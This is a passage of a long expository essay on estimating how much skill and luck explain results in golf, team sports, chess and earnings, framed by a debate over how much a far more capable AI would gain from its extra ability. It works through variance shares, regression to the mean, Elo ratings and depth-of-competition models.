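# Skill and luck in competitive outcomes: how much each explains, and what that implies for a far more capable competitor

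## The question, and the basic arithmetic of skill and luck

The result of almost any contest, whether a chess game, a baseball season or a business career, depends partly on the competitors' skill and partly on chance. Statisticians, economists and sports analysts have built methods for estimating how much each contributes, and their estimates differ widely between fields. The estimates also bear on a dispute about how much an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any human would gain from its extra ability.

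The dispute starts from the everyday observation that the most intelligent people do not hold most of the money or power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (2026) remarks that physicists do not run the world, and suspects that extreme power correlates even more weakly with talent for abstract thought than with height.

Earnings records support a milder version of this. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the scores of 59,000 Swedish men on a compulsory military test with their pay. Average scores rose with pay over most of the range, but levelled off above about €60,000 a year, at a score that roughly one man in six exceeds. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*,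 found no such plateau in Finnish records, where the curve grew steeper towards the top. A follow-up by Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Terviö, whose abstract appears in the Marginal Revolution blog post *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), found the same steepening among more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway, and almost no very low scorers among the top earners. Researchers therefore disagree about the shape of the curve near the top, but much less about how well top earners score. The best-paid 1 per cent of Finnish men average around the 80th percentile of the test, which is high but not exceptional.

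There are three competing explanations. One is that human beings may differ too little in ability for the differences to show. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, draws a scale of intelligence with a village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point and a long empty stretch above them. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, examines that picture. If the picture is right, comparing people reveals little about what a mind much further along the scale could do. Katja Grace doubts it in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something as bad). The best and worst chess players are about 2,000 points apart in Elo rating, a scale of playing strength on which the difference between two players predicts their expected score. An amateur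 is somewhere between 400 and 2,800 points above a player who moves at random. That second range comes from guesses on an internet forum and is too wide to settle much, since the human spread looks enormous beside a gap of 400 points but not beside one of 2,800.

The world may also be too noisy for ability to make much difference. Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that long-run events combine a predictable part, which fairly simple rules already capture, with a chaotic part that nobody can forecast. In his newsletter Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith cites a related claim by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that many real-world tasks have an "irreducible error" that no amount of intelligence removes. Smith adds that in chaotic systems, the tiniest error in measuring the present grows into a huge error in predicting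 the near future.

Or there may be little left to gain above good human play. Grace calls the distance between the best human play and the best possible play "headroom", and some tasks have none. No machine can beat a competent adult at tic-tac-toe, for example. Grace estimates that forks are already 95 per cent as good as they can be. François Chollet, an AI researcher whom Smith quotes, thinks intelligence itself may work this way, and compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which can't continue once the ball is round. This explanation overlaps with the noisy-world one, since a task can lack headroom because it is chaotic. Grace's example is weather forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor assert both that the error is irreducible and that people are already close to it.

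### One equation, three quantities

A short equation helps to keep the explanations apart, and *Luck and Skill in Tournament Golf* (Stigler and Stigler, 2018) defines its terms. A golfer's luck is the part of a score that would change if the golfer replayed the same round under the same conditions, having learned nothing from the first. Skill is the part that would stay the same. Good fortune that follows the same player day after day therefore counts as skill, however little the player did to earn it. A critic can object that a bad bounce has causes like anything else, so "luck" may only be a name for what the observer failed to measure. The objection has force, but the arithmetic does not require settling it.

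Skill affects the result of a contest only to the extent that the competitors differ in it. Stigler and Stigler imagine a tournament among 156 clones of the best golfer in the world. Every player would be superb, but luck alone would decide the winner. If one ordinary golfer joined the field, the difference in skill would be obvious within a few holes.

The usual measure of how far things differ is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Four players who score 2, 2, 6 and 6 have a mean of 4, and each stands 2 away from it, so the variance is 4. Its square root, here 2, is the standard deviation, a typical distance from the mean in the same units as the scores. Now suppose that

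result = b × skill + luck

where b is the return to skill, meaning how much the expected result improves when skill rises by one unit. Multiplying skill by b stretches every distance from the mean by b, and every squared distance by b². If luck is unrelated to skill, the two variances then add up, and the fraction that differences in skill account for is

share of variance = b²·Var(skill) / (b²·Var(skill) + Var(luck))

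Many studies instead report a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. In this model, the square of the correlation between skill and result is the share of variance that skill explains, also called R squared. A correlation of 0.5 therefore means a share of 25 per cent. *Quantifying Skill in Sports with True Score Theory* (2024) sets out the same model without the b, and takes it from the investment writer Michael Mauboussin.

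The assumption that luck is unrelated to skill could be wrong, since better players might also be steadier. Stigler and Stigler checked it on the 66 men who entered both the Masters and the PGA Championship in 2005. They ranked the players by total score, from Tiger Woods down, and found no clear trend in how much each man's rounds varied around his own average.

The ratio depends on the return to skill, the spread of skill among the competitors, and the size of luck. A low share can come from any of them. In the invented figures below, three different changes to the same contest each cut the share from 50 to 20 per cent.

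| Case | b | Var(skill) | Var(luck) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 4 | 16 | 16/32 = 50% |
| Competitors half as spread out in skill | 2 | 1 | 16 | 4/20 = 20% |
| Each unit of skill worth half as much | 1 | 4 | 16 | 4/20 = 20% |
| Luck twice as spread out | 2 | 4 | 64 | 16/80 = 20% |

Someone who knows only the 20 per cent cannot tell which of the three changes took place. But an outsider with 10 more units of skill than the average competitor has an expected lead of 20 if competitors are more alike or luck is larger, and only 10 if each unit of skill adds half as much to the result.

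The claim that people differ too little in ability is about Var(skill). The claim that the world is too noisy for ability to help has to be about b as well as Var(luck), because extra luck of the kind in the last row leaves b unchanged. The claim that little is left to gain does not appear in the table, because it concerns b beyond the range of skill that anyone has observed. The relationship between skill and outcomes might be a straight line across the human range and flatten just above the best people, and the human data would look the same.

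Skill in golf has no unit of its own. Stigler and Stigler measure it in strokes, which makes b equal to 1 by construction, so only the product b²·Var(skill) can be estimated. Separating the return to skill from the spread of skill requires a measure from outside the contest, such as a test score, and even then the split depends on the choice of unit. Stretching the scale to put Einstein further from the village idiot reduces the return to each unit proportionally.

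### How luck averages out

Score a coin toss as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The mean is 0.5, every toss lands 0.5 away from it, and the variance is 0.25. Now toss twice and take the average. A quarter of the time it is 0, a quarter of the time it is 1, and half the time it is exactly 0.5, which gives a variance of 0.125, half as much as before. In general the average of n independent results has 1/n of the luck variance of a single result, because good and bad luck partly cancel. Skill is the same in every trial, so it does not cancel. With n trials the share of variance becomes

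b²·Var(skill) / (b²·Var(skill) + Var(luck)/n)

In golf, skill explains more of the variation in average scores when players play more rounds. Across 108 major tournaments, Stigler and Stigler's median estimates for a single round were a skill variance of 2.5 squared strokes and a luck variance of 8.13. Differences in skill thus account for about 24 per cent of the variance in one round. Over the four rounds of a normal tournament, the luck variance of a player's average score falls to about 2.0, and skill's share rises to 55 per cent. Over sixteen rounds, it would reach 83 per cent with no change in the players' skill.

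A figure for how much luck there is in golf therefore means little without the number of rounds it covers. The same is true of baseball, where *Calculating Skill and Luck in Major League Baseball* (Palmer, 2017) puts the standard deviation of luck in a team's winning percentage at .500 for one game, .188 for a seven-game series and about .040 for a full season of 162 games. Mauboussin's book on the subject, reviewed in *The Success Equation* (*Financial Analysts Journal*, 2017), concludes that a small sample is not enough where luck dominates.

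The division by n holds only if the luck in each trial is independent of the luck in the others. A sore wrist that lasts all week will not cancel out over four rounds, and in the scores it will look just like low skill.

### Regression to the mean

People at the top of a ranking have usually had some luck as well as skill. Next time the skill comes back and the luck, on average, does not, so their results tend to fall towards the middle. This is regression to the mean, and the share of variance gives its size:

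best estimate of skill = mean + share × (result − mean)

with skill in the units of the result. A baseball team that wins 100 of its 162 games finishes 19 wins above the average of 81. The statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *Quantifying luck vs. skill in sports* (2014) reproduces a calculation by the baseball analysts Tom Tango and Phil Birnbaum in which talent accounts for about 69 per cent of the variance in season records. The team keeps 69 per cent of its 19 extra wins, or 13, and the best guess is that it is really a 94-win team.

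Real teams do fall back in this way. Palmer looked at the 177 major-league teams since 1901 that won between 89 and 91 games. They averaged 86.6 wins the next year, close to the true level of 86.5 estimated by a simulation in which only luck changed. Weak teams improved in the same way, with those that won 59 to 61 games averaging 67.5 the following year. However, the match with the simulation is a little closer than it should be. Palmer's simulated teams differed in quality by a standard deviation of 9 wins, as modern teams do, while his own estimates for the decades before 1950 run from about 12.5 to 15. With teams that unequal, luck alone should have pulled a 90-win team back by only a win or two, so some of the fall must have come from teams that really changed as players aged or left.

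Regression to the mean is easy to mistake for a failure of nerve. At the 1996 Masters, Greg Norman led by six strokes going into the last round and lost by five, and the next day's *Chicago Tribune* headline was "Norman Gags". Stigler and Stigler asked how much of the collapse to expect. Norman's first two rounds were 15.8 strokes better than the field's average. Skill accounted for about 46 per cent of the variance in two-round totals that year, so he could expect to keep about 7 of those strokes and take 142.5 over the last two rounds. He took 149. The gap of 6.5 strokes is about 1.5 standard deviations of luck, which they call suggestive but not compelling evidence of a failure of nerve. Allowing for uncertainty about Norman's own skill that week reduces the gap to about 1.3 standard deviations. Rendleman (2020), in *The relative roles of skill and luck within 11 different golfer populations*,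 traced regression to the mean between the first and second rounds of groups ranging from PGA Tour professionals to much weaker amateurs.

The same rule makes the earnings records less puzzling. If men's pay is put on a bell-shaped scale, the top 1 per cent average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. If their test scores average 1 standard deviation above the mean, the correlation between score and pay is a little under 0.4, and scores account for about 14 per cent of the variance in pay. A correlation of that size is enough to produce a modest average score among the top earners, without any special force holding clever people back. The steepening that Terviö found near the top also fits this simple model, because each step in percentile rank covers a longer stretch of the bell curve there. The plateau that Keuschnigg and colleagues found in Sweden does not fit it.

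The remaining 86 per cent is not all luck. A commenter under *Quantifying luck vs. skill in sports* calls it "just sloppy" to predict income from height and education and then label everything left over as luck, since the remainder includes things like work ethic and choice of field. Grace's list of what else helps people gain power includes money, social standing, allies and evident trustworthiness. Most of these last from one year to the next and would still be there if a career restarted from the same position, so they belong with skill in the equation, even though intelligence tests don't measure them.

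## Sports leagues: separating team quality from chance in win records

Golf analysts have to estimate luck from how much a player's rounds vary. A league in which every game ends in a win or a loss makes the job easier, because theory gives the size of luck in advance. If all the teams were equally good, every game would be a coin toss, and the teams' winning percentages after n games would have a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Here p is the average winning percentage, which is one half when every game has a winner and a loser. Real leagues are more spread out than that, and the standard method credits the excess to the teams:

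Var(team quality) = Var(winning percentage) − p(1 − p)/n

Luck's share is then the coin-toss variance divided by the observed variance.

### Two 82-game seasons

Teams in the National Basketball Association (NBA) and the National Hockey League (NHL) played 82 games in each of the two seasons compared below, so luck adds the same variance to winning percentage in both leagues. That variance is 0.25/82, or about 0.00305, which gives a standard deviation of 0.055, or 4.5 wins. If all teams in a league were identical, about two-thirds would finish with 37 to 45 wins.

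The real NBA standings look nothing like this. In SHRP Sports' *Final NBA Conference Standings 2025-26*, win totals range from Washington's 17 to Oklahoma City's 64, with a standard deviation of 13.6. Hockey teams are closer together. In the 2024–25 NHL season, win totals ranged from San Jose's 20 to Winnipeg's 56, with a standard deviation of 8.1, counting overtime losses as losses.

| | NBA 2025–26 | NHL 2024–25 |
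|---|---|---|
| Observed standard deviation of winning percentage | 0.166 | 0.098 |
| Coin-toss standard deviation | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| Standard deviation of team quality | 0.157 | 0.081 |
| Luck's share of the variance | 11% | 32% |

The standard deviations do not subtract, only their squares do. For basketball that means 0.0276 − 0.0030 = 0.0245, whose square root is 0.157.

These figures are rough because thirty or so teams are a small sample for estimating a variance. One standard error either side of the hockey figure spans about 25 to 42 per cent. Treating games as fair coin tosses also slightly overstates luck, because a strong team's results vary less than a fair coin's. Birnbaum acknowledges this in the comments under *Quantifying luck vs. skill in sports*, but notes that a .600 baseball team still has 96 per cent of the coin-toss variance. Oklahoma City, at .780, has only 69 per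 cent. Correcting for this across the league lowers basketball's luck share only from 11 per cent to 10.

### Mauboussin's continuum

Mauboussin used this calculation to place sports on a line from pure luck to pure skill, which he calls the luck–skill continuum. Farnam Street's *Michael Mauboussin, Interview No. 4* gives his two best-known figures, 12 per cent luck for basketball and 53 per cent for hockey. Each figure is based on a handful of seasons, though people often quote them as facts about the two sports. Upcarta's *The Role of Skill vs Luck in Team Sport Winning*, a post by Patrick Ward, lists the seasons and repeats the calculation. The table below adds a last column, calculated from Mauboussin's shares, showing how many games it would take for luck and team quality to contribute equally.

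| League | Seasons | Games per team | Luck's share | Games for an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA (basketball) | 2007–2011 | 82 | 12% | 11 |
| Premier League (English soccer) | 2007–2011 | 38 | 31% | 17 |
| Major League Baseball (MLB) | 2007–2011 | 162 | 34% | 83 |
| National Football League (NFL, American football) | 2007–2011 | 16 | 39% | 10 |
| NHL (hockey) | 2008–2012 | 82 | 53% | 92 |

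The last column is the number of games of .500 ball to add to a team's record when estimating how good the team is. Tango uses this method for baseball, and his own figure, from seasons up to 2009, is 74 games. With those games added, a team that starts 2–6 becomes 39–43, or .476. Birnbaum doubted that 74 could be right for both an 8-game record and a 162-game one, but he worked through the algebra and found that it was. The number depends only on how much teams differ in quality, because the length of the season cancels out.

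The number of games needed for an even split between skill and luck is a better way to compare leagues than the luck share, which depends on season length. It also changes the order. American football has the second-highest luck share on the continuum, but it needs about as few games as basketball to reach an even split. Its luck share would be 11 per cent over an 82-game season, while baseball's would be 84 per cent if its season were cut to 16 games.

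*Randomness in Competitions* (2012) reaches a similar result from how often the weaker team wins, which is 37 per cent of games in both the NFL and the NBA, 41 per cent in the NHL and 44 per cent in baseball. In a model built on these rates, the best team finishes with the best record 45 per cent of the time in the NBA but only 30 per cent in the NFL, almost entirely because the NFL season is shorter. The figure for baseball, which has the least predictable games and the longest season, is 31 per cent.

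Others who have repeated Mauboussin's work get similar results for most of his figures. For three recent seasons, Ward estimates luck's share at about 15 per cent in the NBA and 39 per cent in the NFL. *Quantifying Skill in Sports with True Score Theory* covers longer periods and finds 13.4 per cent for the NBA since 1980 and 34.4 per cent for baseball. It also finds 5.6 per cent for tennis, but that figure comes from the lifetime records of 582 players, and a career includes far more matches than a season.

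Hockey is the exception. Ward puts luck's share at 47.7 per cent for the same seasons, compared with Mauboussin's 53, and suspects that they treated overtime differently. His estimate for recent seasons is much lower, as is the one in the 2024–25 table. Mauboussin's figure, the one most often used to illustrate luck in sport, therefore describes a period when one league's teams were unusually evenly matched.

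Soccer poses a different problem because games can end in draws. Ward counts a draw as a third of a win but keeps the coin-toss formula, and gets 27 per cent luck for the Premier League. Because a draw falls between a win and a loss, results that include draws vary less than coin tosses. His average of 0.462 implies that about 23 per cent of games were drawn. Using the variance of a three-way result lowers luck's share to about 22 per cent.

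### Scoring chances and the spread of talent

Basketball needs 11 games for an even split between skill and luck, and baseball needs 83, partly because a basketball game has more scoring chances. Season length does not explain the difference. Each game is itself a small sample, and more scoring chances make it a larger one. Suppose one team has a 55 per cent chance of winning each point, and whoever wins more points wins the game. The better team would win 59 per cent of games with 5 points and 84 per cent of games with 101.

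Soccer is near the low end of this range, with an average of 2.62 goals a match in one large international sample. According to Columbia Business School's summary of Mauboussin's research, a basketball star can play nearly the whole game and take part in every play, while even the best hockey or soccer player has the stamina for only part of a match. LeBron James averaged nearly 30 points a game in one NBA postseason, while Lionel Messi averaged less than one goal a game over a league season.

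The rest comes from how unequal the teams are. In the basic equation, extra scoring chances raise b, while unequal teams raise Var(skill). As with golf scores, we cannot tell these two effects apart from basketball win records.

### A coefficient for 198 leagues

Aoki, Assunção and Vaz de Melo (2017), in *Luck is Hard to Beat*, applied the same subtraction to 1,503 seasons of basketball, volleyball, soccer and handball in 84 countries. Their coefficient is

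φ = (s² − σ²)/s²

where s² is the variance of the teams' final points and σ² is the variance that equally skilled teams would produce. It is simply 1 minus luck's share. The improvement is in σ², which they calculate from each season's actual rates of home wins, away wins and draws, with the points that each result earns. They also simulate every season many times with equal teams, to see how far φ strays from zero by chance.

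Skill had a detectable effect in every basketball season and in 99.4 per cent of volleyball seasons, but 7 per cent of soccer seasons and 18 per cent of handball seasons looked no different from contests between equal teams. The English Premier League had a φ of about 0.77, which means 23 per cent luck. This is close to the 22 per cent from Ward's data once draws are handled properly. The reported φ for the NBA, above 0.95 in every season, is harder to accept. Over 82 games, it would require a standard deviation of about 20 wins, and even the very unequal 2025–26 season reached only 13.6.

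In a few seasons, teams' records were more even than chance alone would be expected to produce. In Algeria's top soccer division in 2014–15, φ was −1.93, meaning the variance in teams' points was only about a third of what coin tosses would produce. With four rounds to go, all 16 teams could still win the title. Aoki and colleagues suggest that results that offset each other during a season, or collusion between teams, could produce a negative value. The standard method does not account for either, because it treats the luck in each game as independent.

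Aoki and colleagues then asked how many teams a league would have to lose before its results looked random. Their procedure removes the team furthest from the average, recalculates φ, and repeats until φ falls within the range expected from chance. On average it removed half the teams in basketball, 40 per cent in volleyball, 19 per cent in soccer and 14 per cent in handball. In Spain's top soccer division it removed about three of the 20 teams each season, including Real Madrid in all ten seasons and Barcelona in nine. Their conclusion that the remaining teams finish in an essentially random order is too strong, because removing the teams with the most extreme results removes some luck along with the skill, and the test is less likely to detect the remaining differences in a smaller league.

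The φ coefficient describes a season, so for single games they fitted a paired-comparison model, which gives every team a positive strength α. The chance that team i beats team j is

P(i beats j) = α_i/(α_i + α_j)

so a team with three times its opponent's strength wins 75 per cent of the time. Their version uses the points scored as well as the winner, and estimates strength from the salaries of a team's five best-paid players, its players' efficiency ratings, the size of its roster and how long its players have been together. An extra random term for each game absorbs what strength leaves out.

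In the NBA seasons from 2012 to 2016, the team with the lower estimated strength won 36 per cent of games (45 per cent at home and 27 per cent away). Aoki and colleagues call the 36 per cent the luck component, but it is on a different scale from the 11 or 12 per cent for a whole season. Pure luck would produce an upset rate of 50 per cent, and most upsets average out over 82 games. Some of the upsets may not be real, since the model relies on salaries and ratings and will sometimes rate the weaker team higher. Its strength estimates correlate at 0.74 with games won, which leaves nearly half of the variance in wins unexplained.

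### What betting odds add

*How often does the best team win?* (Lopez, Matthews and Baumer, 2017) uses bookmakers' odds instead of win records, covering about 55,000 games in the four big North American leagues between 2006 and 2016. Odds contain more information than a result because they show whether a team was a slight favourite or an overwhelming one.

Betting odds give win probabilities once the bookmaker's margin is removed. In one example, a bettor must stake $127 to win $100 on the Chicago Cubs, and breaks even if the Cubs win 55.9 per cent of the time. A bettor on the Arizona Diamondbacks stakes $100 to win $117 and breaks even at 46.1 per cent. These add up to 102 per cent, and the extra 2 per cent is the bookmaker's margin. Dividing both figures by 1.02 removes this margin, giving the Cubs a 54.8 per cent chance of winning and the Diamondbacks 45.2 per cent.

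Lopez and colleagues found no sign that these probabilities were biased. Home teams won about as often as the odds implied, whether they were long shots or heavy favourites. The researchers modelled the logarithm of each game's odds as the difference between the two teams' strengths, plus a home advantage and some noise, and let the strengths drift between weeks and between seasons. They then drew pairs of teams at random and estimated how often the better one would win on neutral ground.

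| League | Spread of team strength (baseball = 1) | Typical chance that the better team wins | Chance of beating an equal team at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 3.6 | 67% | 62.0% |
| NFL | 3.1 | 64% | 58.9% |
| NHL | 1.3 | 57% | 55.5% |
| MLB | 1.0 | 56% | 54.0% |

About 27 per cent of the basketball pairings and 20 per cent of the football ones were more lopsided than three to one, compared with almost none in hockey or baseball. American football is again close to basketball, although economists' usual measure of balance, the Noll–Scully ratio, makes it look more even than baseball. That ratio divides the observed standard deviation of wins by the one expected if every game were a coin toss, so it grows as teams play more games, while luck's share shrinks.

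The two methods agree fairly well where they can be compared. The hockey teams' strengths had a standard deviation of 0.246 on the log-odds scale, or about 6 percentage points in the chance of winning. Over 82 games, that implies a luck share of about 45 per cent, close to the 47.7 per cent that Ward found for 2008–2012. For baseball, the same conversion gives 43 per cent, compared with Mauboussin's 34 per cent.

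The odds probably understate the differences between teams, because anything bettors fail to notice about a team is counted as chance. Odds can miss these differences and still look unbiased. Home teams in baseball win 54 per cent of the time, so a bookmaker who gave every home team a 54 per cent chance would look unbiased while using no information about the teams. Real odds are much more informative than that. In hockey, baseball and football, the team strengths that Lopez and colleagues estimated from real odds predicted the rest of a season better than a team's record so far.

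### The same sport in another format

League rules change these numbers even when the players and the game stay the same. The NFL schedules each team against some opponents that finished in the same position in their divisions the year before. Good teams therefore face harder schedules, which moves their records towards .500. This narrows the spread of records, so the subtraction method gives a lower estimate of how much teams differ in quality.

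Player drafts narrow the differences in team quality because the worst teams usually get the first choice of new players. Lopez and colleagues estimate that team strengths move 31 per cent of the way back to average between seasons in the NFL and 46 per cent in the NHL, and name the draft as one likely reason. Salary caps also stop rich clubs from buying all the best players. But a draft can widen the gaps if bad teams lose on purpose to get a better pick, which may be why bad NBA teams are further below average than good ones are above it.

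In hockey, the overtime rules also affect win records. About a quarter of NHL games are tied at the end of normal time and go to overtime or a shootout, which Lopez and colleagues describe as roughly a coin flip. Hockey-Reference's *NHL Scores* (2026) shows that after 81 games of the 2025–26 season, Ottawa had won 37 games in normal time and Montreal 34. But Montreal led by 48 total wins to 43 because it had won 14 of its 24 overtime games, while Ottawa had won only 6 of 17.

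Baseball shows most clearly how much luck's share can change within one sport. Palmer's estimates by decade imply that luck accounted for 14 per cent of the variance in season records in 1901–1910 and 39 per cent in 1981–1990. The standard deviation of luck barely changed, from 6.1 wins to 6.3, while that of team quality fell by about half, from 15.3 wins to 7.8. Mauboussin, quoted in Farnam Street's *Michael Mauboussin* (2013), sees luck's share rising in most sports, though not basketball, as players become more alike in skill. A team good enough to win 15 more games than average would have been better than about five teams in six in the 1900s and about 97 per cent of teams in the 1980s, even though luck explained nearly three times as much of the variance in records by then.

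## Chess, Scrabble and other two-player contests: levels of play and upsets

League standings are a fair guide to team quality because the teams play much the same schedule, but chess players share no schedule and most never meet. Statisticians compare them by estimating a strength for each player, choosing the strengths that best explain who beat whom. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, the paired-comparison model that Aoki and colleagues fitted to basketball. It sets a player's chance of winning equal to his own strength divided by the two players' combined strength. Bradley and Terry published the model in 1952, but Ernst Zermelo had devised it for chess in 1929.

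Elo ratings put the same model on a logarithmic scale. If one player is rated D points above another, the formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. This is a logistic curve, shaped like a flattened S. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 per cent, 200 points gives 76, 400 gives 91 and 800 gives 99. After each game, a player's rating moves by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is larger for newcomers, whose strength is less certain. If two established grandmasters have equal ratings and a K of 10, the winner gains 5 points and the loser drops 5.

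The Elo formula works well for strong players. In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, Berg compared its predictions with the results of about 2.1 million games between players rated 2,000 or more. The formula's largest error came from ignoring who moves first. White scored about 0.04 points a game more than predicted, as if White had 35 extra rating points.

### Two reasons for an upset

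According to the Elo formula, a player with a large enough lead almost never loses. That seems wrong for a game like backgammon, where the dice can beat anyone. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, therefore add a second source of upsets. In their model, the chance of beating an opponent is

P(win) = λ/2 + (1 − λ) / (1 + e^(−β·s))

where s is the player's lead in strength. The luck parameter λ is the fraction of games decided as if by a coin toss. Even an infinitely good player loses half of those. Skill decides the remaining games in the Bradley–Terry way.

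The other parameter, β, is the depth of competition, the number of levels between a typical pair of competitors. Jerdee and Newman define a level as the gap in strength at which the stronger competitor wins 73 per cent of the time if there is no luck. One level is about 174 Elo points. The gap between a typical pair is the root-mean-square gap between two competitors drawn at random.

The two invented contests below have the same upset rate for a typical pair.

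| Lead in strength (typical pair = 1) | Shallow, no luck (β = 1, λ = 0) | Deeper, half luck (β = 3.2, λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 67% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 88% | 75% |
| 4 | 98% | 75% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 75% |

In the shallow contest, the weaker player wins 27 per cent of games because the two players are close in strength. In the lucky contest, the players are far apart in strength, but luck alone decides half the games. A newcomer whose lead over an opponent was four times the gap between a typical pair would win nearly every game of the shallow contest, but only three-quarters of the games in the lucky one.

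A contest can be shallow because a given amount of skill makes little difference to the result, or because the competitors are similarly skilled. Depth therefore combines the return to skill with the spread of skill, as the estimates for golf and basketball did.

### Shallow games and deep hierarchies

Jerdee and Newman fitted the model to fifteen sets of results, including some that are only loosely contests. A university department "wins" when another department hires someone who earned a doctorate there. A school pupil "wins" when a classmate names them as a friend but is not named in return. The last column of the table is calculated from the two estimates.

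| Contest | Depth in levels | Luck parameter | Stronger of a typical pair wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrabble tournaments | 0.68 | 0.09 | 65% |
| NBA basketball | 1.01 | 0.13 | 70% |
| Online chess | 1.17 | 0.07 | 74% |
| Men's professional tennis | 1.44 | 0.04 | 80% |
| Men's international soccer | 1.73 | 0.04 | 84% |
| Video game tournaments | 1.77 | 0.07 | 83% |
| School friendships | 3.54 | 0.05 | 95% |
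| Hiring by computer science departments | 4.25 | 0.01 | 98% |
| Hiring by business schools | 4.36 | 0.01 | 98% |
| Vervet monkeys | 6.01 | 0.07 | 96% |
| Dogs | 8.74 | 0.11 | 94% |
| Mice | 26.48 | 0.25 | 88% |
| Hyenas | 100.58 | 0.02 | 99% |

Baboons and sparrows, the other two groups, had depths of 13 and 23. All the sports and games were shallower than any of the social hierarchies. The hyenas' 100 levels mean that when two of these 29 hyenas clashed, the higher-ranked one almost always won, not that dominating a hyena takes more learning than chess does.

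The luck estimates for sports and games are all above zero, but this is weak evidence of luck. Each is an average over the values that fit the data, and since the luck parameter λ can't be negative, the average would be above zero even if the true value were zero. Jerdee and Newman could not rule out zero for any of the sports and games. They also fitted several models to four fifths of the results and used them to predict the rest. For sports and games, a version without the luck parameter predicted about as well as the full model.

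Basketball could still contain a good deal of luck, because low depth and high luck produce similar results when opponents are fairly even. In the invented contests above, the two columns differ by only 5 percentage points at half the typical gap and not at all at the typical gap. They differ clearly only in mismatches, which are rare in sports leagues. The data determine how predictable the games are overall, but many pairs of λ and β give the same predictability. Leaving luck out of the model can change the estimated depth a lot. For the mice, it falls from 26 levels to 2.1, which is close to the figures for sports.

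### Why chess looks shallow

A depth of 1.17 seems far too low for chess, which people study for decades. Bill Robertie, twice world backgammon champion, had earlier counted levels differently, as The Gammon Press' *Comparing Games of Skill and Chance* (2014) describes. His count starts with the best player in the world, moves to someone whom that player beats 75 per cent of the time, then to someone whom the second player beats 75 per cent of the time, and continues down to a complete beginner. The number of steps is the game's "complexity number". Robertie puts chess at 14, go at 40, Scrabble at 10, and backgammon and checkers at 8. Several of these are educated guesses, and he warns that he has no real experience of go, Scrabble or checkers.

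Part of the difference is that Robertie measures the distance from the best player to the worst, while β measures the gap between a typical pair. But Jerdee and Newman report that the best and worst players in their chess data are only 4.2 levels apart, or about 730 Elo points, while Robertie's 14 steps cover about 2,800 points.

The rest of the difference comes from who was in the sample. The chess games were played on the website Lichess in 2016. To keep the calculation manageable, Jerdee and Newman kept only players with at least 200 games and then took a random 5 per cent of them, which left 917 players and 7,007 games. Few players are still beginners after 200 games, so the sample probably included few beginners. The same applies to basketball, which Newman, in the University of Michigan's *‘Shallow’ sports and ‘deep’ social hierarchies* (2024), calls "not actually a shallow sport".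 It looks shallow because high-school players don't compete against NBA professionals.

The number of levels between a typical pair of chess players depends on which players are included. *Measuring skill and chance in games* (Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler, 2017) calculates ratings from 4.25 million tournament games. Across all 235,110 players, the standard deviation of the ratings was 123 points, which puts a typical pair about 1.0 levels apart. Among players with at least 100 games, it was 188 points, or about 1.5 levels. Everyone started on the same rating, and half the players had 11 games or fewer, too few for their ratings to move far.

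Ratings also depend on who plays whom. If a website only paired strong players with each other and weak players with each other, the best of the weak group would win as often as the best of the strong group, and their ratings would be about equal. Duersch and colleagues note that a few games between the groups can in principle correct this. With about 15 games per player, as in the Lichess sample, the correction could be rather weak.

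The choice of competitors also explains why soccer comes out deeper than basketball, although soccer has far fewer scoring chances. The soccer data come from matches between national teams, which differ in skill much more than clubs in one league do. Jerdee and Newman also deleted all draws, which makes soccer look more predictable than it is, because draws are most common between well-matched sides.

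### What counting levels leaves out

Robertie thought that asking what percentage of backgammon is luck was a bad question, and that his chain of players avoided it. The chain allows games of pure skill to be compared with games that use dice. Chris Bray, who wrote about backgammon for *The Independent*, extended the list to blackjack, at 2, and roulette, at 0. But the length of the chain depends on how long each contest lasts, so Robertie used contests of four to five hours throughout, comparing one game of chess with a 25-point match of backgammon.

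A forum post, *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth*, illustrates the problem with two made-up games. In one, "deca-chess", two people play ten games of chess and whoever wins more of them wins the match. Deca-chess has more levels than chess, though it requires the same knowledge. Even a best-of-three match increases the stronger player's chance of winning. Leaving draws aside, a player rated 100 points higher than the opponent wins 64 per cent of single games and 70 per cent of best-of-three matches. To win 70 per cent of single games, the player would need a lead of about 150 points.

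In "coin-chess", the players first toss a three-sided coin. On one side the first player wins, on another the second player wins, and on the third they play chess. If the coin is fair, the world champion would beat a beginner only two-thirds of the time. Each step in Robertie's chain requires a 75 per cent win rate, so coin-chess would have no steps and would score zero, as roulette does. Duersch and colleagues simulated a similar game by replacing a random half of their real chess results with coin tosses. Although nobody had played any worse, the standard deviation of regular players' ratings fell from 188 points to 56.

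Given enough mismatches in the data, Jerdee and Newman's model handles coin-chess correctly and would estimate a luck parameter of two-thirds and the same depth as ordinary chess. It does not solve deca-chess, because playing more games raises β, the depth parameter. A commenter under the forum post adds that a contest in which the taller person wins would have billions of levels. Depth therefore measures how reliably the stronger side wins, which may have little to do with how hard the game is.

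### Upsets in a game without dice

Games between very unequal players are the best place to look for a luck parameter in chess. *What's Wrong With the Elo System?* (Sonas, 2020) covers 22,150 games played between 2017 and 2019 in which players rated in the 1900s met players rated in the 1400s. Under the Elo system, a 500-point lead should give an expected score of 95 per cent, but the stronger players scored 86.6 per cent.

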